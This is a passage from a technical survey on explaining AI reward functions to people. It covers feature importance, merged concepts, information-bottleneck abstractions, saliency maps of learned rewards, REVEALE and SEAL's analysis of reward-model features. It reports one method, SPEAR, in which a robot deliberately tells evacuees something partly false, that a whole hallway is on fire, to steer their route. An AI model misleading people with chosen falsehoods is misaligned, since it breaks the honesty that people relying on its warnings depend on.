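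The method also scales poorly, because the number of subsets doubles with each component, from 16 for four components to more than a million for twenty. The estimate covers only whole components that are missing, so it cannot represent a person who imagines a penalty that does not exist, or one who knows about the lawn penalty but thinks it is 1 point instead of 2. Sanneman and Shah left this approach out of their planned comparison because they wanted to study people who start with no information about the reward.

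Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes (2021), in *One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation*, extended the idea to choosing several statements at once. Their program, SPEAR, first finds the states where the person's plan would go wrong. It then picks a set of statements that covers all of these states while minimising

Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ + L Σₖ Σⱼ vₖⱼxⱼ.

Here xⱼ is 1 if the robot makes statement j and 0 otherwise, and cⱼ is the penalty for making the statement, such as its length. The value vₖⱼ is 1 if statement j would also warn the person away from state k on the route they should take. L is a large number, so the program avoids such statements when it can.

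In one example, two cells of a central hallway are on fire, and the robot says the whole hallway is. This is partly false, but it is short and sends the person to the right exit. SPEAR handled nearly 10,000 candidate statements in under 50 seconds, whereas an earlier exact method took one to two minutes with ten. SPEAR still relies on an estimate of what the person believes. The tests used simulated evacuees and one robot correcting another, so they do not show how people would respond to a false warning, or what people would do later when they needed to use the hallway.

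### Weight is not importance

The simplest way to choose a feature subset is to pick the features with the largest weights. For the delivery robot and a budget of two, these are delivery (20) and people (−6). A reader can then see that route C is bad, but routes A and B tie at 20. Changing the two weights would not break the tie, because both routes deliver the parcel and neither passes any people.

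A better measure for comparing routes is the size of the weight multiplied by how much the feature varies between them:

importance of feature j = |wⱼ| × (largest amount of j − smallest amount of j).

Delivery scores 20 × 0 = 0, because every route has one delivery. Steps score 1 × 4 = 4, lawn scores 2 × 3 = 6 and people score 6 × 2 = 12. The two features to show are therefore people and lawn.

| Features shown | Route A | Route B | Route C | Resulting order |
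|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 8 | 10 | 2 | B, A, C |
| Delivery and people | 20 | 20 | 8 | A and B tied, then C |
| People and lawn | −6 | 0 | −12 | B, A, C |

Of the six possible pairs of features, only people and lawn give the right order. Weight times range also does not depend on units. If each cell is 5 metres wide, the designer could write the step penalty as −0.2 per metre or −200 per kilometre and describe the same robot. Ranking features by weight would put distance last in metres and first in kilometres, while weight times range is 4 in both.

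Importance in this sense depends on the alternatives and the map. If the robot could also stay at home and earn nothing, delivery would vary between 0 and 1 and score 20, the highest of the four. Delivery matters a great deal to whether the robot sets out, but not to which way it goes. On the map with roadworks, where the pavement route takes 16 steps, steps score 10 and replace lawn in the top two. People and steps then give the correct order, A, B, C, whereas people and lawn would still put B first.

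In their feature-ranking test, Sanneman and colleagues asked people to order features by importance but scored the answers by the size of the weights. A participant who ranked the features by their effect on the route would put them in the order people, lawn, steps, delivery. Three of the six pairs would match the order of the weights, for a score of 3/9 = 0.33, slightly below the average for guessing. The instructions for such a test should probably tell participants to rank the features by the size of their weights.

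Hidden features can still change the order of two routes, but their effect is limited. The difference between two routes' totals is the sum of the differences due to displayed and hidden features, and the hidden part cannot exceed the sum of the hidden features' importance scores. With people and lawn on display, the hidden features can shift any comparison by at most 4 points. Routes A and B differ by 6 on the displayed features, as do A and C, so the hidden features cannot reverse either order. With delivery and people on display, the limit is 10, so the hidden features could break the tie in either direction. A display could show this limit next to the subset. It should also state that other features exist, since a reader who saw only penalties for people and grass might not understand why the robot leaves home.

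Scoring features one at a time can fail when they are correlated. Suppose the designer had split the lawn penalty into −1 for grass and −1 for soft ground, and every lawn cell in the neighbourhood is both. The robot behaves as before, but grass and soft ground now score 3 each, less than the 4 for steps. If only two features can be shown, they will be people and steps. Using only those two features on the original map ranks route A first, which is wrong. One remedy is to group grass and soft ground before selecting. Another is to score subsets of features by how well they reproduce the order of the routes, though the number of subsets grows quickly with the number of features.

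Refitting the weights, as LIME does, also deals with correlation, but the new weights can misrepresent the original reward. With a constant of 10, weights of −4 for people and −0.67 for lawn reproduce the three totals of 8, 10 and 2 exactly. The lawn weight has shrunk because crossing the lawn loses 6 points but saves 4 on steps, a net loss of 2 over three cells. A resident using these weights could predict the robot's choice perfectly but would still underestimate the penalty for crossing the lawn. The prediction would also fail on a route that crossed the lawn without saving any steps.

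The best subset for predicting a robot's behavior may also be the wrong one for correcting it. Suppose the robot crosses the lawn because it has learned a weight of −1 per lawn cell instead of −2. Lawn then scores 3 and steps score 4, so the display shows people at −6 and steps at −1. Both weights are correct, and together they predict how the robot ranks the routes (A, B, C). But a resident who wants to know why the robot is on the grass can't find the mistake, because the lawn weight is now too small to be shown.

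## Grouping features into weighted abstractions

When an explanation has no room for every feature, its designer can merge some of them into an abstraction instead of hiding them. Every feature is still represented, but the reader can no longer tell the merged ones apart. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah recommend this when the features are too numerous or too obscure. They planned to choose the concepts for their own abstractions in advance and then find the weights by regression.

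### Fitting one weight to several features

The regression looks for the concept weight that brings the abstraction's totals as close as possible to the true ones. Suppose the delivery robot's designer merges lawn and people into "places to avoid" and leaves delivery at 20 and steps at −1. If c is the number of such places on a route, and y is the number of points that lawn and people together contribute to its total, the least-squares weight is

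w = Σ cy / Σ c².

Route A has three lawn cells (c = 3, y = −6), route B has nothing to avoid, and route C has two cells next to people (c = 2, y = −12). The weight is therefore (−18 − 24)/(9 + 4) = −42/13, or about −3.23.

The designer could instead merge steps and lawn into "ground covered", which counts one for each step and adds one for each lawn cell. The three routes then have counts of 9, 10 and 6, and the merged features contribute −12, −10 and −6 points. The fitted weight is −244/217, or about −1.12.

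| | Route A (lawn) | Route B (pavement) | Route C (people) | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 8 | 10 | 2 | B, A, C |
| "Places to avoid" at −3.23 | 4.3 | 10 | 7.5 | B, C, A |
| "Ground covered" at −1.12 | 9.9 | 8.8 | 1.3 | A, B, C |

A reader who knows only about "places to avoid" will correctly predict that the robot takes the pavement. But if roadworks close the pavement, they will wrongly expect it to walk past people instead of crossing the lawn. A reader who knows only about "ground covered" will expect it to cross the lawn even when the pavement is open.

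Fitting the weights better would not correct either mistake. Route A has three places to avoid and route C has two, so any negative weight puts A below C. Route A covers less ground than route B and is otherwise equal to it, so any negative weight puts A first. By choosing which features to merge, the designer determined which mistake the reader would make before running the regression.

Goodness of fit is also a poor guide to which features to merge. The mean squared error of the three totals is 14.8 for "places to avoid" and only 1.9 for "ground covered", yet "ground covered" gets the robot's route wrong. Squared error gives the most weight to large errors, such as the 5.5 points by which "places to avoid" overrates route C. But routes A and B differ by only 2 points, so small errors can reverse their order.

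The fitted weight also depends on the examples in the regression. If a neighbourhood has 95 lawn cells and 5 cells next to people, and the designer fits "places to avoid" to individual cells, the weight is the average penalty, (95 × −2 + 5 × −6)/100 = −2.2. A resident would conclude that the robot loses 2.2 points for passing a person, when it actually loses 6. Averaging distorts rare features with large penalties the most, and these are often the features people most need to know about.

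Merging features loses nothing when they have the same weight per unit, or when they always occur together in the same proportion. A designer can also make the weights match by changing the units. If "disturbance" counts one point for a lawn cell and three for a cell next to a person, a weight of −2 reproduces every total. But the three-to-one trade-off is then part of the definition of "disturbance", and a reader who skips the definition will miss it.

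### Where the concepts come from

Sanneman and Shah name two sources for their concepts, and both start from the vocabulary of the explanation's readers. Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, worked on predictions from medical records. Their main dataset described patients by 989 codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures, but a psychiatrist thinks in terms of conditions such as anxiety. They wanted a model that predicts from such conditions, with definitions the psychiatrist can inspect.

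Each concept in their model is a list of codes, and it applies to a patient who has at least one of them. A logistic regression then gives each concept a weight. To build the lists, the user first names one code for each concept, such as "generalized anxiety" for anxiety. The algorithm tries every code it has not yet proposed for the concept and shortlists those that would most improve the predictions (the top 5% in the main experiments). From these it proposes the code that the user seems most likely to accept, judging by how often the code appears in the same records as codes the user has already accepted or rejected. If the user accepts, the code joins the list and the algorithm refits the weights.

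The user's veto keeps out codes that would improve the predictions but don't fit the concept's meaning. For example, an insomnia code might make the anxiety concept more predictive, but most psychiatrists would not call insomnia anxiety. Lage and Doshi-Velez tested the procedure with simulated users who accepted any code from a hand-written list. After ten proposals per concept, the learned concepts agreed with the hand-written ones 78% of the time on the psychiatric data, compared with 65% for the best alternative. On restaurant reviews, the figures were 71% and 61%.

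The concept model was easier to understand but less accurate than a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is hard to inspect. The concept model correctly classified 78% of restaurants as good or bad, compared with 94% for the random forest. The gap was smaller on the psychiatric data, where the concept model reached 61% and the random forest 67%. But the concept model did better than a regression restricted to a similar number of raw features, which reached 70% on the restaurant data and 59% on the psychiatric data.

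An earlier workshop version, *Human-in-the-Loop Learning of Interpretable and Intuitive Representations*, includes a session with a practising psychiatrist, where the task was to predict whether a patient would get an atypical antipsychotic within a year of a first antidepressant. The finished model had weights of 0.704 for insomnia, 0.589 for anxiety and −0.231 for overweight. The psychiatrist found most decisions "almost instantaneous because it fits a mental model", but hesitated over codes that were related to a concept but not clearly part of it, such as type II diabetes for overweight. The final "overweight" list contained two diabetes codes and a diabetes drug, so someone who read only the name and the weight would misjudge which patients the −0.231 applies to.

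To apply this procedure to a reward, a designer would replace the medical outcome with the reward and the logistic regression with a linear one. A yes-or-no concept discards amounts. In the robot's example, if "passes a place to avoid" is true of routes A and C, its fitted weight is −9 and both routes get a total of 5. The veto checks only whether features belong together in meaning, so a group can contain features with very different weights. Most people would group lawns and pedestrians under "places to avoid", although the robot's penalty for one is three times its penalty for the other.

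Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, collected concepts by asking people who had tried the task. For Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes a box to a target, graduate students played two modified versions and described what seemed relevant to each action. Six students supplied 25 concepts for one version, and seven supplied 38 for the other. The researchers then trained a classifier for each of the more common concepts to detect whether it applied in an image of the game.

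Their explanations answer a person who proposes a different plan from the agent's. If the person's plan would work but cost more, the program explains the extra cost in terms of concepts. It doesn't average over the situations that a concept covers, as a regression does, but takes the cheapest of them:

C_abs({c₁, …, cₖ}, a) = min{C(s, a) : concepts c₁, …, cₖ all hold in state s}.

The explanation is then a lower bound, such as "attacking with the skull on your left costs at least 500". If the bounds for the steps of the person's plan add up to more than the cost of the agent's plan, this proves that the agent's plan costs less. The program looks for a proof that uses few concepts. If it finds none with the whole vocabulary, it reports that the vocabulary is insufficient.

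This would give the robot's "places to avoid" a minimum cost. Leaving the delivery aside, an ordinary step costs 1, a step onto the lawn 3 and a step next to a person 7, so a step onto a place to avoid costs at least 3. A resident who proposes the lawn route can add up three ordinary steps and three places to avoid and get at least 3 + 9 = 12, which is more than the pavement route's 10. For the route past people, the bound is only 4 + 6 = 10, which doesn't exceed the pavement route's cost, so the program would report that it needs another concept. "Next to a person" would be enough. The regression's −3.23, by contrast, is wrong for every cell it describes, and the reader can't tell this from the number.

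Because of that caution, a bound gives little indication of how strong a penalty usually is, and the method explains one comparison at a time instead of the whole reward. The method also depends on the classifiers, so Sreedharan and colleagues compute a probability that each explanation is correct and allow for classification errors.

In their user studies, 16 of 20 responses favoured the concept-based explanation of costs over a list of each action's cost, even though the list was shorter. Another experiment concerned the rules of Sokoban rather than its costs. Players who read which unmet condition had made an action fail finished a puzzle in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for players who saw a heat map of the image regions that mattered to an agent.

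### What a concept should express

*State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) proposes three requirements for a concept to be useful in explaining tasks that involve a sequence of decisions. The concept should come from human knowledge of the task, which rules out "higher Q-value" but allows "capturing a queen". It should relate to the goal, so "king safety" qualifies in chess while "knight on A4" does not. It should also apply to many situations, as "checkmate" does, rather than to a single board position.

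Das and colleagues' requirement about goals is too loose for abstracting a reward, where a concept must represent something the reward directly depends on. If a chess program gets a reward only for winning, king safety has no weight in that reward. It matters because safe kings help to win games, so it affects the total reward the program can expect from a position. A reader who found "king safety" in a list of weighted concepts might conclude that the program would protect its king even when a sacrifice would win the game.

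Their two test games fall on opposite sides of this distinction. For Lunar Lander, in which a player fires engines to settle a spacecraft on a pad, they took the concepts from the game's existing reward function, which covers factors such as position, speed and tilt. For the board game Connect 4, they took concepts such as blocking an opponent's win from a strategy guide. They then also used these strategic concepts as rewards, giving the agent extra points in training whenever one applied, which helped it learn faster.

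Das and colleagues measured how much people's own play improved after watching a trained agent with explanations. They scored play by average reward per action, so the study is closer to a test of behaviour than a test of features. Among 75 Connect 4 players, those who read concept-based explanations improved more than those who saw only the agent's moves, or the moves with their estimated values. Among 105 Lunar Lander players, the full concept explanations gave no such advantage. Players improved reliably more than the comparison groups only when the program both left out concepts that were irrelevant at that moment and combined repeated explanations over several steps. The explanations named concepts without giving weights, but the results suggest that replacing features with concepts may not shorten an explanation enough, particularly in a fast game where the same few concepts apply at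 nearly every step.

Developers can also build the concepts into a reward before training it. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) does this for reward models trained on people's preferences between responses. The model represents each response by concepts such as helpfulness and correctness and computes the reward from them, so no separate regression is needed to approximate the reward. Someone has to label the concepts in the training data, but labelling every concept for every pair of responses is too expensive. The method therefore selects the labels with the highest expected information gain. In tests, this made concept learning more efficient without making the model worse at predicting preferences.

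### Choosing the groups automatically

All these methods rely on a person to supply or approve the concepts. Hand-made abstractions did well in Sanneman and Shah's 2022 comparison of reward explanations, but someone has to make them for each new task and decide how coarse they should be. Sanneman and colleagues instead generate abstractions with the information bottleneck, a method for compressing data while keeping what is useful for predicting something else. The method is appealing partly because human vocabularies seem to work in a similar way. Studies of many languages have found that their colour words come close to the best possible balance between few words and precise meanings.

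In this application, X is the input to the reward, such as a cell on a map, Y is the reward there, and Z is the group to which the abstraction assigns the input. The method looks for the grouping that maximises

I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z).

I stands for mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. I(Y; Z), the informativeness, is how much the group reveals about the reward. I(X; Z), the complexity, is how much it reveals about the exact input. β sets how heavily complexity is penalized, so raising it produces fewer and coarser groups.

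Complexity is the average over inputs of the Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL[P(Z|X) ‖ P(Z)], which measures how much knowing the input changes the group probabilities. If every input belongs to exactly one group, this reduces to −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), where p(z) is the share of inputs in group z. A single group has a complexity of 0 bits, two equal groups have 1 bit, and eight equal groups have 3 bits.

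To judge an abstraction, Sanneman and colleagues use reward distortion, the mean squared error of the best prediction of the reward from the group:

D = (1/N) Σ (Ŷ(Z) − Y)².

The best prediction Ŷ for each group is its average reward.

Suppose the delivery robot's map has four cells of plain pavement, two of lawn and two next to people. If we again ignore the delivery, a step onto pavement earns −1, a step onto lawn −3 and a step next to people −7.

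| Groups | Complexity (bits) | Distortion | Route that looks best |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cells together | 0 | 6 | A and C tied |
| Lawn / pavement and people | 0.81 | 6 | A and C tied |
| People / pavement and lawn | 0.81 | 0.67 | A |
| Pavement / lawn and people | 1 | 2 | B |
| Pavement / lawn / people | 1.5 | 0 | B |

Separating only the lawn adds complexity for no benefit, because pavement and people together average −3, the same as the lawn. Separating only the people is far better, since the pavement and lawn rewards are close. This split has the lowest distortion of any two-group split, including the more complex one that separates only the pavement.

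However, a reader who plans with this abstraction would also cross the lawn, because it values every pavement or lawn cell at −1.67, which makes the ten-step detour look wasteful. Distortion measures the error in single cells, but a route's value is the sum of many cells, so small errors in the same direction can outweigh a large error in a cell the route avoids. A designer who wants people to predict behaviour from an abstraction should test it by planning with it as well as measuring its distortion.

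The table also shows why distortion is more useful here than informativeness. Separating only the lawn and separating only the people both keep 0.81 bits about the reward, but the distortion is 6 in one case and 0.67 in the other. Mutual information depends on how well the groups distinguish the values −1, −3 and −7, but not on how far apart those values are. Sanneman and colleagues chose distortion over informativeness because rewards are continuous numbers and because they thought distortion was closer to what people mean by a good explanation.

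### Testing complexity and distortion on people

Sanneman and colleagues hypothesized that a reader's understanding would fall as distortion rose, and that the reader's workload would rise with complexity. If both hypotheses are correct, a designer can set a maximum workload, find the corresponding level of complexity, and show the least distorted abstraction at that level.

Their first experiment used a grid of 25 squares with two reward functions. In the "Manhattan" grid, one square was worth +1, and the reward fell by 0.33 with each step away from it, down to a minimum of −1. In the random grid, each square had a random value between −1 and +1. For each grid, the researchers listed every square with its reward and passed the list to an existing information bottleneck program, which produced a series of groupings from coarse to fine. Participants saw the groupings as heat maps.

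More complex efficient groupings are also less distorted, so it is hard to separate the effects of complexity and distortion in an experiment. The researchers therefore also used the program to make groupings that preserved each square's horizontal position instead of its reward. These groupings divided the grid into vertical strips, and they could be as complex as the reward-based ones while preserving much less information about the reward. A third set preserved vertical position. With five levels of complexity for each of the three targets, there were 15 heat maps per grid, each with one to eight regions.

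The second experiment followed the same plan with 122 colours. One reward function was the amount of blue in a colour. The other divided the blue scale into eight bands with jumbled rewards, so nearly identical colours could have very different rewards. The misleading groupings were based partly on the amount of red. When the program sorted the colours into two groups by redness, the groups' average blue values were 0.43 and 0.47, so the heat map gave almost no information about the reward.

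The researchers excluded six of the 51 people who completed the grid survey and two of the 47 who completed the colour survey, because they failed attention checks or gave incomplete answers. Each participant saw one heat map for each of the two reward functions in their survey. They ranked features, drew the best path and filled in the NASA Task Load Index. The table gives the rank correlations.

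| Reward function | Feature ranking and distortion | Best demonstration and distortion | Workload and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random grid | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Manhattan grid | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (p = 0.13) |
| Colour, smooth | −0.47 | Weak, not significant | 0.24 (p = 0.06) |
| Colour, jumbled | −0.40 | Weak, not significant | 0.18 (p = 0.11) |

The link between distortion and feature ranking is the best-supported result, since it is significant for all four rewards. However, the line that Sanneman and colleagues fitted to the grid data gives a low feature-ranking score even at zero distortion, 0.35 on a scale that runs to 1.

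The evidence on workload is weaker. When each reward was analysed separately, complexity correlated significantly with workload only in the random grid. When the researchers combined the two rewards in each experiment and allowed for some people reporting more workload than others, complexity was a significant predictor in both experiments. Each additional bit added about 34 points in the grid and 39 in the colour task. The fitted workload at zero complexity was 80 in the grid and 156 in the colour task, so a colour chart with no information had a higher fitted workload than a grid map with two bits (about 147). Different people took the two surveys, but the gap suggests that the task and its presentation can affect workload more than the number of groups does, so a workload ceiling worked out for one task would not carry over to another.

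Sanneman and colleagues also warn that the relationship may not be linear, because an abstraction that is too simple could be hard to use and so raise workload again.

In the colour experiment, distortion may have failed to predict the paths that people drew for reasons beyond the extra translation step and lucky guesses. The delivery robot example shows that distortion does not always predict how good a route a reader will choose, even if the reader plans perfectly. Some of the noise could therefore come from the measure rather than the participants. One could test this by computing the best path for a planner that treats each heat map as accurate, and comparing its score with people's scores.

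The researchers also tentatively suggest that smooth rewards may suit abstraction better than jumbled ones, because the correlations with feature ranking were stronger for the Manhattan grid and the smooth colour reward. The differences are modest, but the idea is plausible for a map, where neighbouring squares with similar rewards form a region that a reader can see quickly. In a random grid, squares of similar value may lie far apart, so an efficient group can look like scattered patches.

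Both experiments also had few possible inputs, with 25 squares in one and 122 colours in the other. The program had to list every input, and a reward with 40 yes-or-no features has about a trillion combinations. Sanneman and colleagues expect approximate versions of the method to work on larger problems, but they did not test any here. The method also needs the true reward for each input, so an abstraction of a learned reward would reproduce whatever the agent had learned, including its mistakes. That is what a person checking the agent needs, provided averaging within the groups doesn't hide the mistakes.

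A heat map also avoids the problem of naming the groups, because the reader can see which squares belong together. Most rewards have no such map. If the information bottleneck put "pavement" and "lawn" in one group and "next to a person" in another, someone would still have to name the groups, and some efficient groups may have no natural name. Lage and Doshi-Velez's veto could help by rejecting groups that make no sense to the reader, though this would add some distortion.

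## Finding features in a learned reward model

Unlike the delivery robot's features, which already had names, a neural reward model's features are unnamed, so a feature-based explanation requires either recovering named features from the model or designing the model around them. Researchers have traced scores back to a model's inputs, fitted the scores to labels assigned by another program, and built models whose internal features can be described in words.

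Features found in these ways can mislead. A feature may be misnamed, for example if one called "politeness" responds to exclamation marks. A correctly named feature may accompany high scores without causing them. Even a correct list of causes may not help people predict or correct the reward, and only a test with people can show whether it does.

### Tracing scores back to inputs

In 2020, Michaud, Gleave and Russell published *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, which they believed was the first work to use neural-network interpretability methods on rewards. They trained networks to reproduce the rewards of simple games, then computed saliency maps, which show how strongly the output depends on each part of the input. For small images they used the gradient, the rate at which the reward changes as each pixel changes. For larger images they blurred one region at a time and recorded how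 much the predicted reward changed.

In one game, an agent on an 11 × 11 grid earns 1 for covering a goal block, which appears in one of two corners. The reward network received images from before and after each move. The true rule depends on both, because the first image shows where the goal is and the second shows whether the agent has covered it. But saliency maps showed that the network's output depended almost entirely on the second image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned a simpler rule, which outputs 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 if not. Both rules give the same output in this game because the agent hides the goal when it covers it.

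They tested the guess with handmade images. When they removed the goal, the network's output was close to 1, even though the agent hadn't reached a goal. When they added a second goal and the agent covered one of the two, the output was close to 0. The saliency map had suggested which input mattered, but they needed the edited images to learn how the network used it.

The method also exposed a shortcut in the reward model learned for Seaquest, an Atari game. The model relied most on the score display, which changes when the player earns a point. When the researchers removed the display, the predicted rewards became much noisier. In Breakout the display updates one step late, so it didn't help predict the reward, and the network relied on the position of the ball.

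We can learn little about behaviour from either finding. Policies trained on the faulty goal-block reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true one, even in a new version of the game with two goals. The fault would matter if the grid contained an object that destroyed the goal blocks, because the agent would then earn its reward by touching that object. Saliency maps can therefore reveal a serious error, but they also reveal many differences that don't change the best policy.

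Another option is to fit a simpler model to the reward and explain that model. Michaud and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos that does this with decision trees, which predict a value by applying a series of tests to the features. The method ranks features by their importance both across all states and in single states. Russell and Santos argue that people can trust the explanation if the two rankings are well correlated.

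For the delivery robot, a tree might predict −7 for any cell next to a person, and otherwise −3 for lawn and −1 for pavement. These predictions are right for every cell in a neighbourhood where people stay off the grass. But if someone stands on the lawn, a step onto the grass beside them earns −1 − 2 − 6 = −9, while the tree still predicts −7. Both rankings could put people first and lawn second without revealing this error. Michaud and colleagues preferred to analyse the network directly for a similar reason, since a simplified model may leave out the faults that a safety check is meant to find.

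### Relearning a reward from rejected explanations

Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein use attributions to correct a reward as well as to inspect it. Their REVEALE framework, from *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, is meant for cases where several rewards fit the training data equally well. Suppose the drivers in a dataset always stop for people walking dogs, and no dog ever appears alone. A self-driving car could learn to stop for pedestrians, for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for any object, including a plastic bag, because all four rewards fit the data.

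The 2024 overview *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* gives an example in which a tester asks a car to explain its reward in a state where a person is crossing with dogs. The car attributes 0.25 to the pedestrian, 0.15 to the dogs, 0.5 to the combination and 0.1 to other objects. From the low figure for dogs, the tester can see that the car may not stop for a dog crossing alone, although the data contain no such case.

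The agent starts from pairs of trajectories that someone has ranked. It considers many candidate rewards R and judges each by how well it accounts for the rankings, using

P(τ₁ ranked above τ₂) = e^(βR(τ₁)) / (e^(βR(τ₁)) + e^(βR(τ₂))),

where β sets how closely the rankings follow the reward. It then shows the tester the attributions of the most probable reward in a set of test states. If the tester rejects one, the agent draws another candidate reward and shows its attribution for the same state, and the tester picks the better of the two. The agent rules out every reward whose own attribution is closer to the worse one, finds the most probable reward among the rest, and repeats the tests until it passes them all. For neural rewards, where ruling out candidates exactly would be expensive, the agent adds a penalty for wrong attributions to its training loss.

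If people in the delivery robot's neighbourhood stand only at bus stops, the robot can't tell a weight of −6 for people and 0 for bus stops from the reverse, and more routes through the same streets won't help. The tester sees the attributions (−6, 0) and (0, −6) and picks the first. A candidate with weights (−4, −2) survives because its cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way, is 0.89 to the first attribution and 0.45 to the second. The choice eliminates a candidate with weights (−2, −4), for which these two values are swapped. The tester would need further comparisons to remove the remaining penalty on bus stops.

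When the reward is linear, the gradient is the list of weights and is the same in every state, so the tester is checking the full reward. This helps with features that never occur in the training data, since their weights still appear in the gradient. Mahmud and colleagues prove that a single exact attribution from the tester removes all ambiguity, but for a linear reward, a tester who can supply one has already written out the reward. They also show that each ranking of two random attributions halves the set of possible rewards on average, so seven rankings would remove more than 99% of it. They note that real attributions may not be random, and in their experiments accuracy peaked at 64 ranked explanations for linear rewards and 256 for neural ones.

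They tested REVEALE in five small simulated tasks, each with a gap or a misleading correlation in the training data. Water always lay in the same places, dogs always came with people, lava never appeared, roads with good mobile reception tended to have bad accident records, and coins and enemies had fixed colours. The test environments broke these patterns. The table shows the average reward that agents collected in the test environments, with rankings as feedback.

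| Source of the reward | Water | Dogs | Lava | Roads | Coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked trajectories only | −6.33 | −4.19 | −7.72 | −6.20 | 0.00 |
| Plus gradient explanations | 2.00 | −2.01 | −2.50 | −4.41 | 29.11 |
| Plus LIME explanations | 2.00 | −2.01 | −2.50 | −5.07 | 29.34 |
| Plus saliency explanations | 2.00 | −15.6 | −5.50 | −4.51 | 28.57 |
| True reward | 2.00 | −2.00 | −2.50 | −3.58 | 29.34 |

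Gradient explanations brought agents close to the best possible reward in four of the five tasks and helped considerably in the fifth. Adding more ranked trajectories did not have this effect. Accuracy stopped improving beyond 128 trajectories for linear rewards and 1,024 for neural ones, because the extra trajectories had the same gaps.

Saliency explanations did worse because they showed the size of each gradient but not its sign. The delivery robot's saliency would be (20, 1, 2, 6), which fits 16 different rewards, including one that gives the robot 6 points for each cell next to a person. Mahmud and colleagues conclude from their accuracy results that all three kinds of explanation improve on trajectories alone. But in the dog task, saliency feedback lowered the reward collected from −4.19 to −15.6, and the earlier workshop version, *REVEALE* (2023), shows the same reversal, so an explanation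 that identifies the important feature but omits its direction can evidently be worse than none.

The feedback was almost certainly simulated. The paper reports no human participants, and it averages results over 60 random seeds, each with a new dataset. That comes to 60 × 64 = 3,840 rankings for one kind of explanation in one linear task. The theory also assumes that the tester never makes a mistake and measures similarity the same way the agent does. The experiments show only that correct answers would be useful, although the overview describes such checks as simple and effective for non-experts. The experiments don't show whether people can answer correctly, particularly when a tester has to compare two lists of numbers that are both partly wrong.

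These tasks also came with named features, so nobody had to check whether a feature labeled "dog" represented dogs. A reward model that scores text takes words as input, and highlighting the words that affect a score does not show whether the model rewards honesty or length.

### Labelling outputs and fitting the scores

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) describe each output using named features in ordinary language, then measure how the reward model's score varies with those features. They used a public dataset of 160,800 pairs of dialogues from the AI company Anthropic. The dialogues in each pair differ mainly in the last response, and a person had chosen the response that seemed more helpful or less harmful. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, labelled every dialogue for 19 features. Two were "target" features, helpfulness and harmlessness, which developers want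 a reward model to value. The other 17 were "spoiler" features, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which a model might learn to value by accident.

Revel and colleagues then fitted the reward model's scores to the labels with a linear regression:

r(tᵢ) = αᵢ + Σ β_τ tᵢ(τ) + εᵢ.

Here r(tᵢ) is the score of a text from pair i, and tᵢ(τ) is 1 if the text has feature τ and 0 if not. The constant αᵢ accounts for what the two texts share, such as the prompt, and εᵢ is the part of the score that the features do not explain. The coefficient β_τ is the feature imprint, which is how many points higher the score is when the feature is present and the other features are the same.

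They compared two versions of a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant, from before and after training on the Anthropic data. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Suppose two responses to a prompt are alike except that one is harmless but plain and the other is harmful but eloquent. We would expect the earlier model to favour the harmful response by 0.85 + 1.40 = 2.25 points, and the later one to favour the harmless response by 2.09 − 0.81 = 1.28. The later model's scores run from −8.5 to 6.2, so these differences are noticeable but not overwhelming.

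Since αᵢ is the same for both texts in a pair, a feature's imprint depends on pairs where only one text has it. GPT-4 Turbo gave both texts the same labels for helpfulness and harmlessness in 73% of pairs. The imprints of these two features therefore come from the other 27%, which is still more than 40,000 pairs. Revel and colleagues also dropped any feature if the others predicted more than 80% of its variation, because a regression can't reliably separate the effects of features that nearly always occur together.

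An imprint depends on the quality of its labels. In an appendix to the 2024 preprint, Revel and colleagues had two smaller language models, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, label a random 1% of the dataset. The models largely agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on harmlessness and somewhat less on helpfulness. On sentiment and eloquence, the labels were in some cases entirely uncorrelated. The 0.81 for eloquence therefore reflects GPT-4 Turbo's labels, which may differ from a reader's idea of eloquence.

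Agreement between language models is also weaker evidence than agreement with people, since the models may share errors. After training, the reward model still scored the rejected response higher in 26% of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo's labels favoured the human choice in 86% of pairs where both versions of the reward model agreed with that choice, but in only 34% of pairs where both disagreed. Some of the human choices were probably careless or close to arbitrary. But the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo may also have learned the same idea of harmlessness from similar training text, and these data can't separate the two explanations.

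Testing whether a feature affects the score requires changing the feature. Revel and colleagues had Mistral 7B reword 1% of the dataset and told it to alter only vocabulary and grammar. They then looked for pairs where the reward model agreed with the human choice before the rewording but not after. Overall agreement fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they examined, only sentiment had a statistically significant effect. The odds of a new disagreement were 1.13 times as high when the preferred response became less positive, and 1.12 times as high when the rejected response became more positive.

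Eloquence had no significant effect in this test, despite its imprint of 0.81. The test may have missed an effect, since it covered about 1,600 pairs and counted only changes large enough to reverse a ranking. Or the reward model may respond to something that usually comes with eloquence, such as detail. The test did not cover harmlessness, the feature with the most striking change, because the analysis concentrated on texts whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels had stayed the same. Its imprint of 2.09 is a well-measured association, but its causal role remains a plausible guess.

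A list of 19 features with coefficients looks much like the delivery robot's full reward and is short enough to test on people in the same way, though Revel and colleagues did not do so. A reader would also need to know how much of the score the list leaves unexplained, because that remainder, εᵢ, may be large for any particular response, whereas the robot's four weights determine every total exactly.

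### Building the features into the model

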